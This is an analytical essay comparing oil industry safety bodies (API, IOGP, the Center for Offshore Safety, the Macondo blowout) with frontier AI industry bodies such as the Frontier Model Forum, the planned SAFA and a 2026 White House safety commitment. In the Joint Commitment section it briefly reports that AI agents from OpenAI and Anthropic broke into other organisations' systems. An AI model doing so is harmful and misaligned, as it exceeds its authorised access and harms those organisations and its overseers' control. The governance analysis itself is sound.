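# Oil industry safety standard-setting as a precedent for frontier AI industry bodies

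## The oil industry's safety bodies and the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout

In industry standard-setting, companies in the same industry write common technical and safety rules for themselves, usually through an association they fund. The oil and gas industry has one of the longest records of doing this. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute (API) has published standards since 1924, and federal regulators have turned many of them into law, although API is also the industry's main lobbyist. This record is a precedent for developers of the most capable AI models, who have recently begun to write shared safety practices through their own industry bodies.

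The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) collects safety data and publishes guidance for companies worldwide. API created the Center for Offshore Safety (COS), one of its units, after the April 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. A blowout is an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well. This one destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 workers.

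### The companies on an offshore well

Oil companies often own an offshore lease jointly and choose one company, usually the one with the largest share, as the operator. The operator is mainly responsible for obeying the safety rules, according to *Regulatory Reform* (2012), a chapter in a study of the blowout by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. But the operator does little of the physical work. It hires a drilling contractor, which supplies the rig and much of the crew, and service companies for specialised jobs such as pumping cement. At Macondo, the operator was BP, the drilling contractor was Transocean, and Halliburton did the cementing.

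In US federal waters, contractors worked 58.4 million of the 69.5 million hours that operators reported for 2025, according to the *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which became the federal offshore safety regulator in 2011. In drilling and its allied services, the contractors' share was 93 per cent. A rule that binds only the operator therefore applies to most of the people on a rig only indirectly, through contracts.

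In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its final report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) argued that the whole industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, depends on its worst performers. This is partly because companies do not own the oil under federal waters and cannot drill there without government approval. A government that loses confidence in the industry can withhold approval from careful and careless firms alike. The Commission thought this shared risk gave companies a motive to police one another. However, each firm pays the full cost of its own precautions while its competitors share the benefit, which weakens that motive. The Commission concluded that the industry would not reduce its risks adequately without effective government oversight.

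### API and IOGP

API grew out of the First World War, when the companies left by the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil and their independent rivals worked together for the first time to supply fuel to the armed forces. The industry founded API on 20 March 1919. API now says that it began as a standards-setting organisation, which slightly overstates the case. The original charter, as API quotes it, lists cooperation with the government, trade in petroleum products, the industry's general interests, and the improvement of members and study of the relevant arts and sciences. An encyclopedia entry, EBSCO's *American Petroleum Institute (API)*, adds that the industry also wanted to coordinate its individualistic companies and so avert government regulation as far as possible.

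According to Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*, API created its standards department in 1923 and issued its first standard, on drill pipe threads, in 1924. They count nearly 700 standards and recommended practices since then. API's *Standards* gives a current total of more than 800. Winter (2022), writing for API in *Safety first, safety always*, reported that some 275 of its standards concern offshore work. API has about 600 member companies, including the largest producers, small independents, pipeline owners, refiners and service firms.

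API's mission is to promote safety across the industry and to influence public policy in the industry's favour. Its members fund it as their trade association, and it also sells subscriptions to its standards and runs certification programmes based on them. The National Commission thought API's lobbying compromised its reliability as a standard-setter.

IOGP has fewer members and a wider geographical reach. It was founded in London in 1974 as the E&P (exploration and production) Forum and took its present name in 1999, according to *International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP)* (Dike, 2026). Its chief executive, Graham Henley, told Energy Voice in 2024 that the early members mainly shared weather data for the northern North Sea, and that the first committees dealt with forecasting and offshore structures. IOGP began to collect safety data only in 1985. Henley said the industry's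 fatal accident rate had fallen by 90 per cent since then, and that IOGP had contributed to the improvement but could not claim the credit for it.

Swapcard's *IOGP*, a 2026 conference profile, puts the membership at around 100 organisations, including private and state-owned oil companies, service companies and national associations. All of them pay fees on a published scale. For 2026, IOGP (2026) set a base fee of £30,000 and multiplied it by up to ten, depending on a company's production and the number of regions in which it operates. A very large producer active in every region pays £300,000, plus €222,200 towards the Brussels office. A service company with worldwide operations pays £45,000 plus €55,550 and has no vote.

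For this money members get guidance documents, equipment specifications and data. Their own employees do most of the committee work, with support from a secretariat (IOGP, *Structure and governance*). The best-known product is an annual report on deaths and injuries among members and their contractors, onshore and offshore. IOGP (2026) published the edition on 2025 data in June and describes the underlying database as the largest in oil and gas production. Companies submit their figures voluntarily, not as a condition of membership. IOGP also lobbies through IOGP Europe, which calls itself the association's "European advocacy arm" and represents about 30 companies that account for 70 per cent of oil and gas production in the European Union.

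### Standards, regulations, audits and accreditation

People in the industry use "standard" loosely for almost any technical document an association issues. In the stricter sense, a standard sets requirements that a product or procedure must meet before anyone can claim that it conforms. API's 1924 thread standard is a simple example, since pipes from different makers screw together only if their threads have the same dimensions. A recommended practice advises a company how to do something and usually leaves it more discretion. API's Recommended Practice 75 (API RP 75), from 1993, covers offshore safety management, including how a company should analyse hazards and control changes to its equipment and procedures.

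Neither kind of document is legally binding by itself. A regulation is, because a government agency issues it under powers from the legislature and can punish violators. An agency can also make a private document binding by naming it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. API RP 75 became binding this way in October 2010, when the Interior Department required every operator in federal waters to run a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS).

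An audit examines whether a company does what the relevant document requires. SEMS operators must commission one from an outside firm every three years, as the director of COS explained to a Senate committee (Holmes (2021), in *Testimony of Russell Holmes*). Accreditation is a judgement on whether an audit firm is competent, and COS makes that judgement for SEMS. In 2022 it was the only organisation the federal government recognised for this purpose, and five audit firms held its accreditation.

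The American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates US standards, accredits the process by which API drafts its documents. That accreditation concerns procedure, so a standard produced through an accredited process can still require very little of the companies that follow it.

### Worker injuries and process safety

Occupational safety is about preventing harm to individual workers, such as falls, sprains and injuries from dropped objects. Process safety is about preventing rare, large accidents such as blowouts, refinery explosions and major gas leaks, which can kill many people at once. The National Academies use "system safety" to mean much the same thing as process safety.

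The distinction matters because injuries are easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe. Offshore companies in US waters recorded 75 injuries and illnesses in 2025 that kept someone off work or normal duties, and 87 less serious ones, so managers can track changes from year to year. Catastrophes are too rare to track this way. There were 79 reported losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009, and none became a major spill. A company could conclude from that record that its defences were working, when it might only have been lucky.

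BP is the standard example. The company reported in its sustainability review for 2009 that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. But in March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety rather than process safety.

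Some specialists think that this diagnosis has gone too far. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, objects that falls, falling objects and helicopter crashes still kill people and deserve the attention they get. It adds that the industry has long had methods for analysing process hazards, such as API's RP 14C for production equipment. This is a fair correction to any suggestion that the industry ignored process safety, but measurement is still difficult. The blog also calls for better programmes to keep workers alert to rare, high-consequence events once memories of the last disaster fade.

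### The Macondo blowout

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, with 126 people aboard, was finishing an exploratory well about fifty miles off Louisiana. The crew was preparing for "temporary abandonment", which means sealing a well so the company can return to it later. At that stage, cement at the bottom of the well should keep oil and gas out, and the weight of the drilling fluid, known as mud, provides a second barrier. The cement was bad, and Halliburton's mixture had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Its managers let the job proceed, apparently without first confirming a good result. The crew then carried out a negative-pressure test, in which they reduced the pressure inside the well and watched for signs that fluid was leaking in from the rock. The signs were there, but the people on the rig misread them and judged the test a success.

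The procedure for securing the well then called for removing drilling mud that served as the second barrier and could have been left in place. Oil and gas entered the well. The crew missed the early signs and, in the first minutes of the blowout, failed to divert the mud and gas away from the rig. The blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed that should close a well in an emergency, failed to seal it. The gas exploded. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees, and 17 others were seriously injured. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 86 days, and the official estimate in BSEE's *Aggregated Data of OCS Oil and Gas Industry Activities* (2025) is 4,928,100 barrels.

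Much of the later evidence comes from three investigations. President Obama set up the National Commission in May 2010, and it reported in January 2011. The National Academies published their report in 2012. The Chemical Safety Board, which had already investigated BP over Texas City, published a study of Macondo in several volumes between 2014 and 2016. In *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011), the Commission's co-chairs traced most of the mistakes to management failures across BP, Halliburton and Transocean. They noted that many of the risky decisions, "whether purposeful or not", had saved the companies time and money.

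The usual indicators would have shown little of this. BP's recent drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. Five weeks before the explosion, consultants surveying the Deepwater Horizon for Transocean found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". But about 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

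### What the federal rules left out

The regulator in 2010 was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency that also leased out the seabed and collected the revenue. Its rules mostly prescribed particular equipment and operations, and they had not kept up with the move into deep water. The National Commission found no meaningful federal requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement. Regulations also did not specify how to conduct a negative-pressure test or what result counted as a pass, and no official had to review the result. The National Academies thought a compulsory review before work continued might have exposed the failed seal. MMS may not have had the staff for such reviews, since it employed about one inspector for every 54 offshore facilities in the Gulf.

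How much these gaps mattered is still disputed. In July 2026 the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* attributed the disaster mainly to operational failures by companies rather than to organisational deficiencies in MMS. The companies did make the errors, and a federal inquiry found evidence that they had also broken existing rules. But almost no rules covered cementing and the pressure test, where the sequence began.

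The department made its argument during a reorganisation. It had dismantled MMS after the blowout, and by October 2011 one bureau handled leasing and another, BSEE, handled safety. The 2026 order recombined the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration, but left revenue collection in a separate office and kept the existing safety regulations, including SEMS, in force. Former investigators of the pre-2010 arrangements warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

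### The Center for Offshore Safety

The National Commission urged the industry to set up its own safety body, separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API). In March 2011 API responded by creating the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) within its Global Industry Services division, which also develops standards and sells certification. COS has a governing board of up to 24 people from oil producers, drilling contractors, service companies and industry associations. Delimatsis and colleagues found that API approves the board's members, the charter and the annual plans, and reviews whatever COS produces for its members or the public.

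Besides accrediting audit firms, COS gathers safety data from its members, writes guides to good practice and circulates "Safety Shares", one-page anonymous accounts of real incidents for crews to discuss before a job. Until 2021, API members paid separate dues to take part. Those with an interest in US offshore work now join at no extra charge, and companies outside API pay $5,000 a year. API's general budget presumably covers much of the rest of COS's costs.

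COS has looked small by number of companies but much larger by hours worked, because the biggest producers belong. In March 2021, before the new terms could have much effect, it had 18 members: 11 operators, three rig contractors and four service companies. Roughly 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors were working in US waters. Its director, Holmes, wrote in 2025 that members had logged more than 55 million hours in 2023, which is about 77 per cent of the total in the regulator's figures. The share for 2024 was 78 per cent. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, several smaller Gulf operators remained outside, and the only drilling contractors to have joined were Helmerich & Payne and Valaris, not Transocean.

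## The bodies AI developers have set up or proposed

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have worked together on safety for a much shorter time than oil companies have. Their one established body dates from 2023. In September 2026, three of them were reportedly planning a second, and at the end of that month six companies signed a joint promise at the White House to have outsiders audit their safety controls.

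### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the FMF's *Publications*. On its home page, the FMF calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" with three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance research on AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It deals mainly with severe risks to the public, such as models that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack.

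The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three conditions for membership. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have a track record of safety, demonstrated through documents, review processes and research, and clearly intend to contribute. These terms keep FMF very small. API admits small independent producers, whereas an AI company without the means to work at the frontier cannot join FMF, however careful it is.

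The annual report names six directors, one from each member company and none from outside. Most work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Technical specialists take part at a lower level, in working groups such as the one on biological risk, which also includes outside experts.

FMF reported operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If the six members supplied all of it in equal shares, each paid $500,000 for 2025. That is somewhat less than the largest producers pay IOGP in total, and IOGP has many more members. FMF's budget is enough for a small staff, meetings and reports, but it would cover little testing of the members' models.

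FMF's founders and several philanthropic donors set up a separate fund for research grants, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023 with about $12 million. The Meridian Institute, another non-profit, ran it at first, and FMF took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would wind down. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grantee, SecureBio, built a test of 322 questions, illustrated with micrographs and photographs, that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, which makes it one of the more concrete results of FMF's work.

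### What FMF has published

By the end of July 2026, FMF had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Many of them concern frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers state which model capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities would trigger.

Four of the technical reports, published between April and August 2025, cover the main parts of such a framework. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* covers classifying risks and deciding how much capability is too much. *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers testing models for that capability, *Frontier Mitigations* covers safeguards, and *Third-Party Assessments* covers checks by outsiders. FMF intended the series as practical help for companies that already had a framework or were writing one.

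The 2026 publications leaned towards security and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. A technical report in February was about advanced cyber risks. Briefs covered security practices for agents in June and agents that use biological tools in July. Other briefs dealt with incident reporting, how far people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities. Members also exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats under an agreement they signed in March 2025.

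FMF does not call any of these documents a standard. It presents the report on capability assessments as a "snapshot of current practices", and a May 2025 brief on biological risk as an account of "emerging industry consensus". Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. This caution is reasonable in a field where methods go out of date within months. But a snapshot of practices gives companies no definite requirements to meet, unlike API's 1924 thread standard, which gave dimensions that a pipe could be checked against. FMF's mandate is to *support* standards development. In September 2025, for instance, it commented on an outline for a testing standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

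That comment was one of five that FMF filed with US agencies between September 2024 and March 2026. FMF also testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. In February 2024 it became a founding member of a consortium run by the federal AI Safety Institute, now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None of this gives FMF's documents legal force. The annual report mentions no inspections of members and no penalties for ignoring the guidance. FMF's clearest power over companies is deciding which ones can join.

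### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a more ambitious body, a new American organisation that would test the leading models before developers released them. He wrote that its funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because it would have to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large amounts of computing. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency.

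OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

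The most detailed summary of that report is 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to 李, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would specify what companies must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made. It would also certify outside auditors, much as COS accredits the firms that audit offshore operators.

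The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models and wanted further tests in addition to CAISI's. Nobody had decided how the two organisations would divide the work.

It was also unclear which companies SAFA would cover. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many of the developers who release their models for anyone to download, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the reports had not set out any enforcement powers.

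The three companies had wanted a body with federal oversight before they decided to do without the government. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. Stan attributes the draft's failure to a lack of support inside the Trump administration, and 李 also points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

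This history makes it hard to see SAFA simply as an attempt to keep regulators away. But it also means the plan no longer has the part of the FINRA model that lets a government agency overrule the industry.

The people the group discussed for the senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI research non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached all the candidates. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive, a charter or any members beyond themselves.

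### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, five days after the SAFA report, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a short document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. News reports also call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The signing followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

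Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are both signatories and FMF members. Amazon and Microsoft are FMF members but did not sign, and Nvidia and xAI signed but are not members.

Trump published the text on his social media platform, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company undertakes to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

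1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are working and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
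4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promised to take the steps whether or not that happened.

The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The absence of a new regulator may help to explain why Zuckerberg and Huang, who had reportedly opposed the draft executive order, were both willing to sign.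 Trump also spoke of setting up a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not say who might sit on it (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

The original text gave no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed deadlines with officials from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance.

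These deadlines make the promise easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls must also cover certain "critical areas", which the parties have not fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

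The order of the dates is also awkward. Companies must choose an auditor a month before they need any internal standards for the auditor to apply. SAFA is supposed to certify auditors but may not exist until 2027, so companies will probably choose their first auditors before anyone has decided who is qualified.

### The case for letting developers go first

Supporters of these arrangements mostly appeal to expertise, speed and the state of Congress.

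The argument from expertise is that outsiders cannot easily judge frontier models. Trump told reporters that the models were very complex and that it was very hard to bring someone in to examine them. Hassabis's point about money supports the same argument, because a testing body needs scarce specialists and expensive computing, and the developers have both. This is a good reason for developers to pay for the testing and share what they know, but a weaker reason for them to decide what counts as a pass, since a government agency or an independent board could set the passing level and still rely on the industry for staff and funds.

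The record on speed is mixed so far. The Joint Commitment had firm dates within ten weeks of signing, and its first obligations fall due about three months after signing, which is fast for any rule-making process. But governments can also move quickly when they already have a text. The Interior Department was able to make API RP 75 compulsory six months after the Macondo blowout because the industry had written it long before. That precedent supports writing AI standards now, even for people who want a regulator to enforce them later.

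After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and called consensus "elusive". If no law is coming, a voluntary promise is better than nothing. However, the White House is partly responsible for the deadlock, since Trump, as Duball notes, continues to oppose federal AI legislation.

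Supporters differ on how much the Joint Commitment achieves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei said the agreement was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

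### Objections

Many critics think voluntary promises are too weak. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the harm from developers' decisions falls on the public. According to Ethics.dev, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argued that companies under commercial pressure to release more capable systems are unlikely to hold back because of a promise. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

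Commercial rivals worry instead that the standards will be strong enough to hurt them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In the Cohere blog post *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. 李 reports similar fears that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who might have no part in drafting its rules.

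Both complaints could turn out to be right, though they seem to conflict. A standard that requires what the largest companies already do costs them almost nothing and may add little safety, but a smaller firm might have to build the same procedures from scratch. How much this matters depends on whether anyone outside SAFA comes to rely on its approval. If customers or the government start to demand a SAFA certificate, the three founders will have real power over their competitors. If nobody does, SAFA will have little power over any company, including the founders.

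Critics also object that the laboratories are quietly shaping who gets to police them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026). The Joint Commitment leaves each company to hire its own auditor, and SAFA's founders would help decide which auditors qualify. Offshore operators have much the same arrangement with COS.

New organisations may also be a substitute for action. One person who had worked with FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new body, whether or not it solves the problem. FMF's history gives this some support, since three of its four founders now think they need another organisation. Microsoft, the fourth, is not one of the three planning SAFA and did not sign the Joint Commitment. But its president, Brad Smith, called in October for industry and governments to create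 "real and effective safety standards", according to Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026).

The AI companies' leaders also have political ties. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, and other AI executives and investors were among its largest donors. This does not prove that donations bought a lenient agreement, but it means that separating FMF or SAFA on paper from the companies' lobbying would not remove the conflict of interest that the National Commission saw in API.

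### The oil and AI bodies compared

FMF most resembles IOGP, because both publish guidance and help members exchange information without inspecting anyone. SAFA would combine API's work on standards with COS's work on auditors. COS's accreditation matters because federal rules require the audits. The main difference is that no federal law requires the audits SAFA would certify people to carry out.

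| Body | Founder | Funder | Tasks | Power over members | Link to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | US oil companies, 1919 | Members' dues, sales of standards, certification fees | Writes standards, certifies, lobbies | Can grant or refuse certification; its standards are not binding by themselves | Regulators have written many of its standards into law |
| IOGP | Oil and gas companies, 1974 (as the E&P Forum) | Members' fees, scaled to production and reach | Collects safety data, publishes guidance and specifications, lobbies in Europe | Little; members submit safety data voluntarily | Lobbies EU institutions through IOGP Europe |
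| COS | API, 2011 | Probably API's general budget for the most part, plus fees from companies outside API | Accredits audit firms, collects data, writes guides | Decides which firms may audit SEMS programmes | In 2022, the only accreditation body the federal government recognised for SEMS |
| FMF | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Industry; revenue of $3 million in 2025 | Identifies best practices, manages research grants, helps members share information | Admission criteria; no published inspections or penalties | No formal role; comments on policy and testifies to Congress |
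| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not announced; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money | Standards for pre-release testing and incident reports, certification of auditors, possibly testing | Not set out | No government oversight planned; division of work with CAISI undecided |

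## Who writes the standards, and how members' interests shape them

API writes its standards in committees, where the companies that will use the standards hold many of the votes. Under API's published rules, outsiders have more say in these committees than API's reputation as a lobby might suggest. But API's members and staff keep several important decisions for themselves.

### How a document becomes an API standard

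Under the American Petroleum Institute's current rules, *Procedures for Standards Development* (2025), work on a new or revised standard starts with a request form. The form covers the business need, the experts and money required, a timetable, and the likely effects on safety and the environment if API does nothing. Drafting normally cannot begin until the policy committee for that subject area approves the request. Only API member companies can vote on that committee, so an outsider who wants a standard on cement testing, for example, normally needs the members' consent first.

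A standards committee drafts the text. Anyone with a "direct and material interest" in the subject can join, even if they don't belong to API. The chair decides who votes, in consultation with API staff, and no company gets more than one vote. The voting group usually has at least ten members, whom API sorts into interest categories. The three traditional categories are users (including operators), manufacturers and service suppliers, and "general interest", which can include independent consultants. Committees can add categories for government, universities, and labour or consumer groups.

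No category of member, such as operators or suppliers, may hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard, so operators can't pass one alone. But operators and suppliers can each hold a third, and a standard needs two-thirds to pass, so together they can adopt a text that every general-interest member opposes. Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to vote against operators too often, because operators are their customers.

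The 2025 edition closed some loopholes. Trade associations no longer count as a separate interest category, and consultants must disclose whom they represent. A consultant whom API pays to work on a standard cannot vote on that work.

American Petroleum Institute ballots generally stay open for six weeks, and several on its public list for mid-2026 ran for six or seven. A standard passes if a majority of eligible members vote and at least two-thirds of the yes and no votes are in favour. In a group of 30, a standard could pass with 16 people voting and 11 of them saying yes. An interviewee in World Oil's *The standards development process, part 3* (2024) said that consensus also requires broad support from every category of stakeholder, but the written procedures set no minimum for any one category.

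Anyone who votes no has to give a reason, or the vote does not count towards the two-thirds. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits API's process, has the same default rule in its *1.7 Consensus Vote*. The reason can be "philosophical", and the objector does not have to suggest better wording. The committee must try to resolve the objection. If it accepts the point and makes a substantive change to the text, the change goes back to the voters. If it rejects the point, it must explain why in writing and tell the objector about the right to appeal, as ANSI's *1.6 Consideration of views and objections* also requires. The other voters then see the unresolved objection and can change their votes.

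*Voting Options in Standards Development*, a guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes a negative vote as a way for one person "to force a conversation", because the draft cannot advance until the group has addressed the objection. At API, the group can do so by finding the objection unpersuasive, so a lone objector can delay a standard but not veto it.

Appeals can challenge only procedure. Objectors have 15 days to appeal (30 before the 2025 edition) and must pay $500, which API can waive for hardship. API's standards director consults the committee chair, an API executive and API's lawyers, then chooses the appeal panel, usually three or more people with no direct part in the dispute. API's lawyers must also approve every standard before it is final.

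The committee must revise, reaffirm or withdraw a standard within five years of publication, with a possible two-year extension. API staff can withdraw a standard earlier, after consulting the committee, if they decide it is no longer "in the interests of the industry", a test that need not involve safety.

### Why ballots pull standards down

A simple model with invented numbers shows how voting can weaken a standard even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose nine firms have safety practices at levels 1 to 9, one firm at each level, and each firm votes only for a requirement it already meets. A requirement at level 1 gets nine votes, and each level above that gets one vote fewer. If a standard needs six votes, or two-thirds of the nine, the highest requirement that can pass is level 4, one level below the median firm.

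| Votes needed | Highest requirement that passes | Firms that must improve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple majority) | 5 | 4 |
| 6 (two-thirds) | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 (unanimity) | 1 | 0 |

Firms that vote for the standard already meet it, so only those that vote against it have to change. The more votes the rules require for approval, the fewer firms that leaves, and if the vote must be unanimous, the standard requires only what the worst firm already does.

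Capture usually means that the people a rule-maker is supposed to restrain have influenced its decisions to serve their own interests. In the model this happens without bribes or secret deals, because the firms that a rule would restrain are also the voters. Level 4 is only an upper limit, since a policy committee controlled by cautious members might never approve a proposal that strict.

Outside voters raise the safety requirement, but perhaps by less than one might expect. If three outsiders who support any level of safety join the nine members under the same two-thirds rule, a standard needs eight of twelve votes, and the requirement rises from 4 to 5. With nine outsiders, half of all voters, it rises to 7. If the outsiders are suppliers who vote as their customers do, it may not rise at all.

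A credible threat from a regulator can lead to a stricter standard. Suppose an agency will impose level 7 unless the industry agrees on something first. Every firm below 7 would prefer 6 to 7, so a standard at 6 could pass unanimously. However, if the agency would also accept 4, the weaker firms have a strong reason to hold out for 4. The threat therefore works only if the agency is willing to reject a weak standard.

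Fear of sharing the blame for another company's accident also helps raise the standard. Every company can lose access to the seabed after one company's disaster, so a firm might spend somewhat more to make its competitors safer. If every firm is willing to improve by one level, the requirement that passes rises from 4 to 5, and if every firm is willing to improve by two, it rises to 6.

The model fits some standards badly. Most firms gain from a common pipe thread and nobody loses much, so members have little reason to vote for a worse one. Engineers on a committee may also follow their professional judgement even when it costs their employer money. The model applies best to expensive safety measures that mostly benefit other people.

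### The National Commission's verdict on API

The Commission that investigated the Macondo blowout concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that API's role as the industry's principal lobbyist had "compromised" its ability to set reliable standards for drilling safety. API regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make operations safer, because they might cost its members money, and for years it had opposed the rule that became SEMS. The Commission also reported that API's safety standards had increasingly failed to reflect the industry's best practices and had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could easily meet. The Interior Department relied on those standards for its regulations, so the federal rules had the same weaknesses.

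This dependence gives members a reason to be cautious when they vote. A company might willingly follow a strict recommendation in its own operations but oppose the same text as an API standard, because it could become compulsory the next year. An association that lobbies against expensive regulation has the same reason to keep its standards cheap to comply with.

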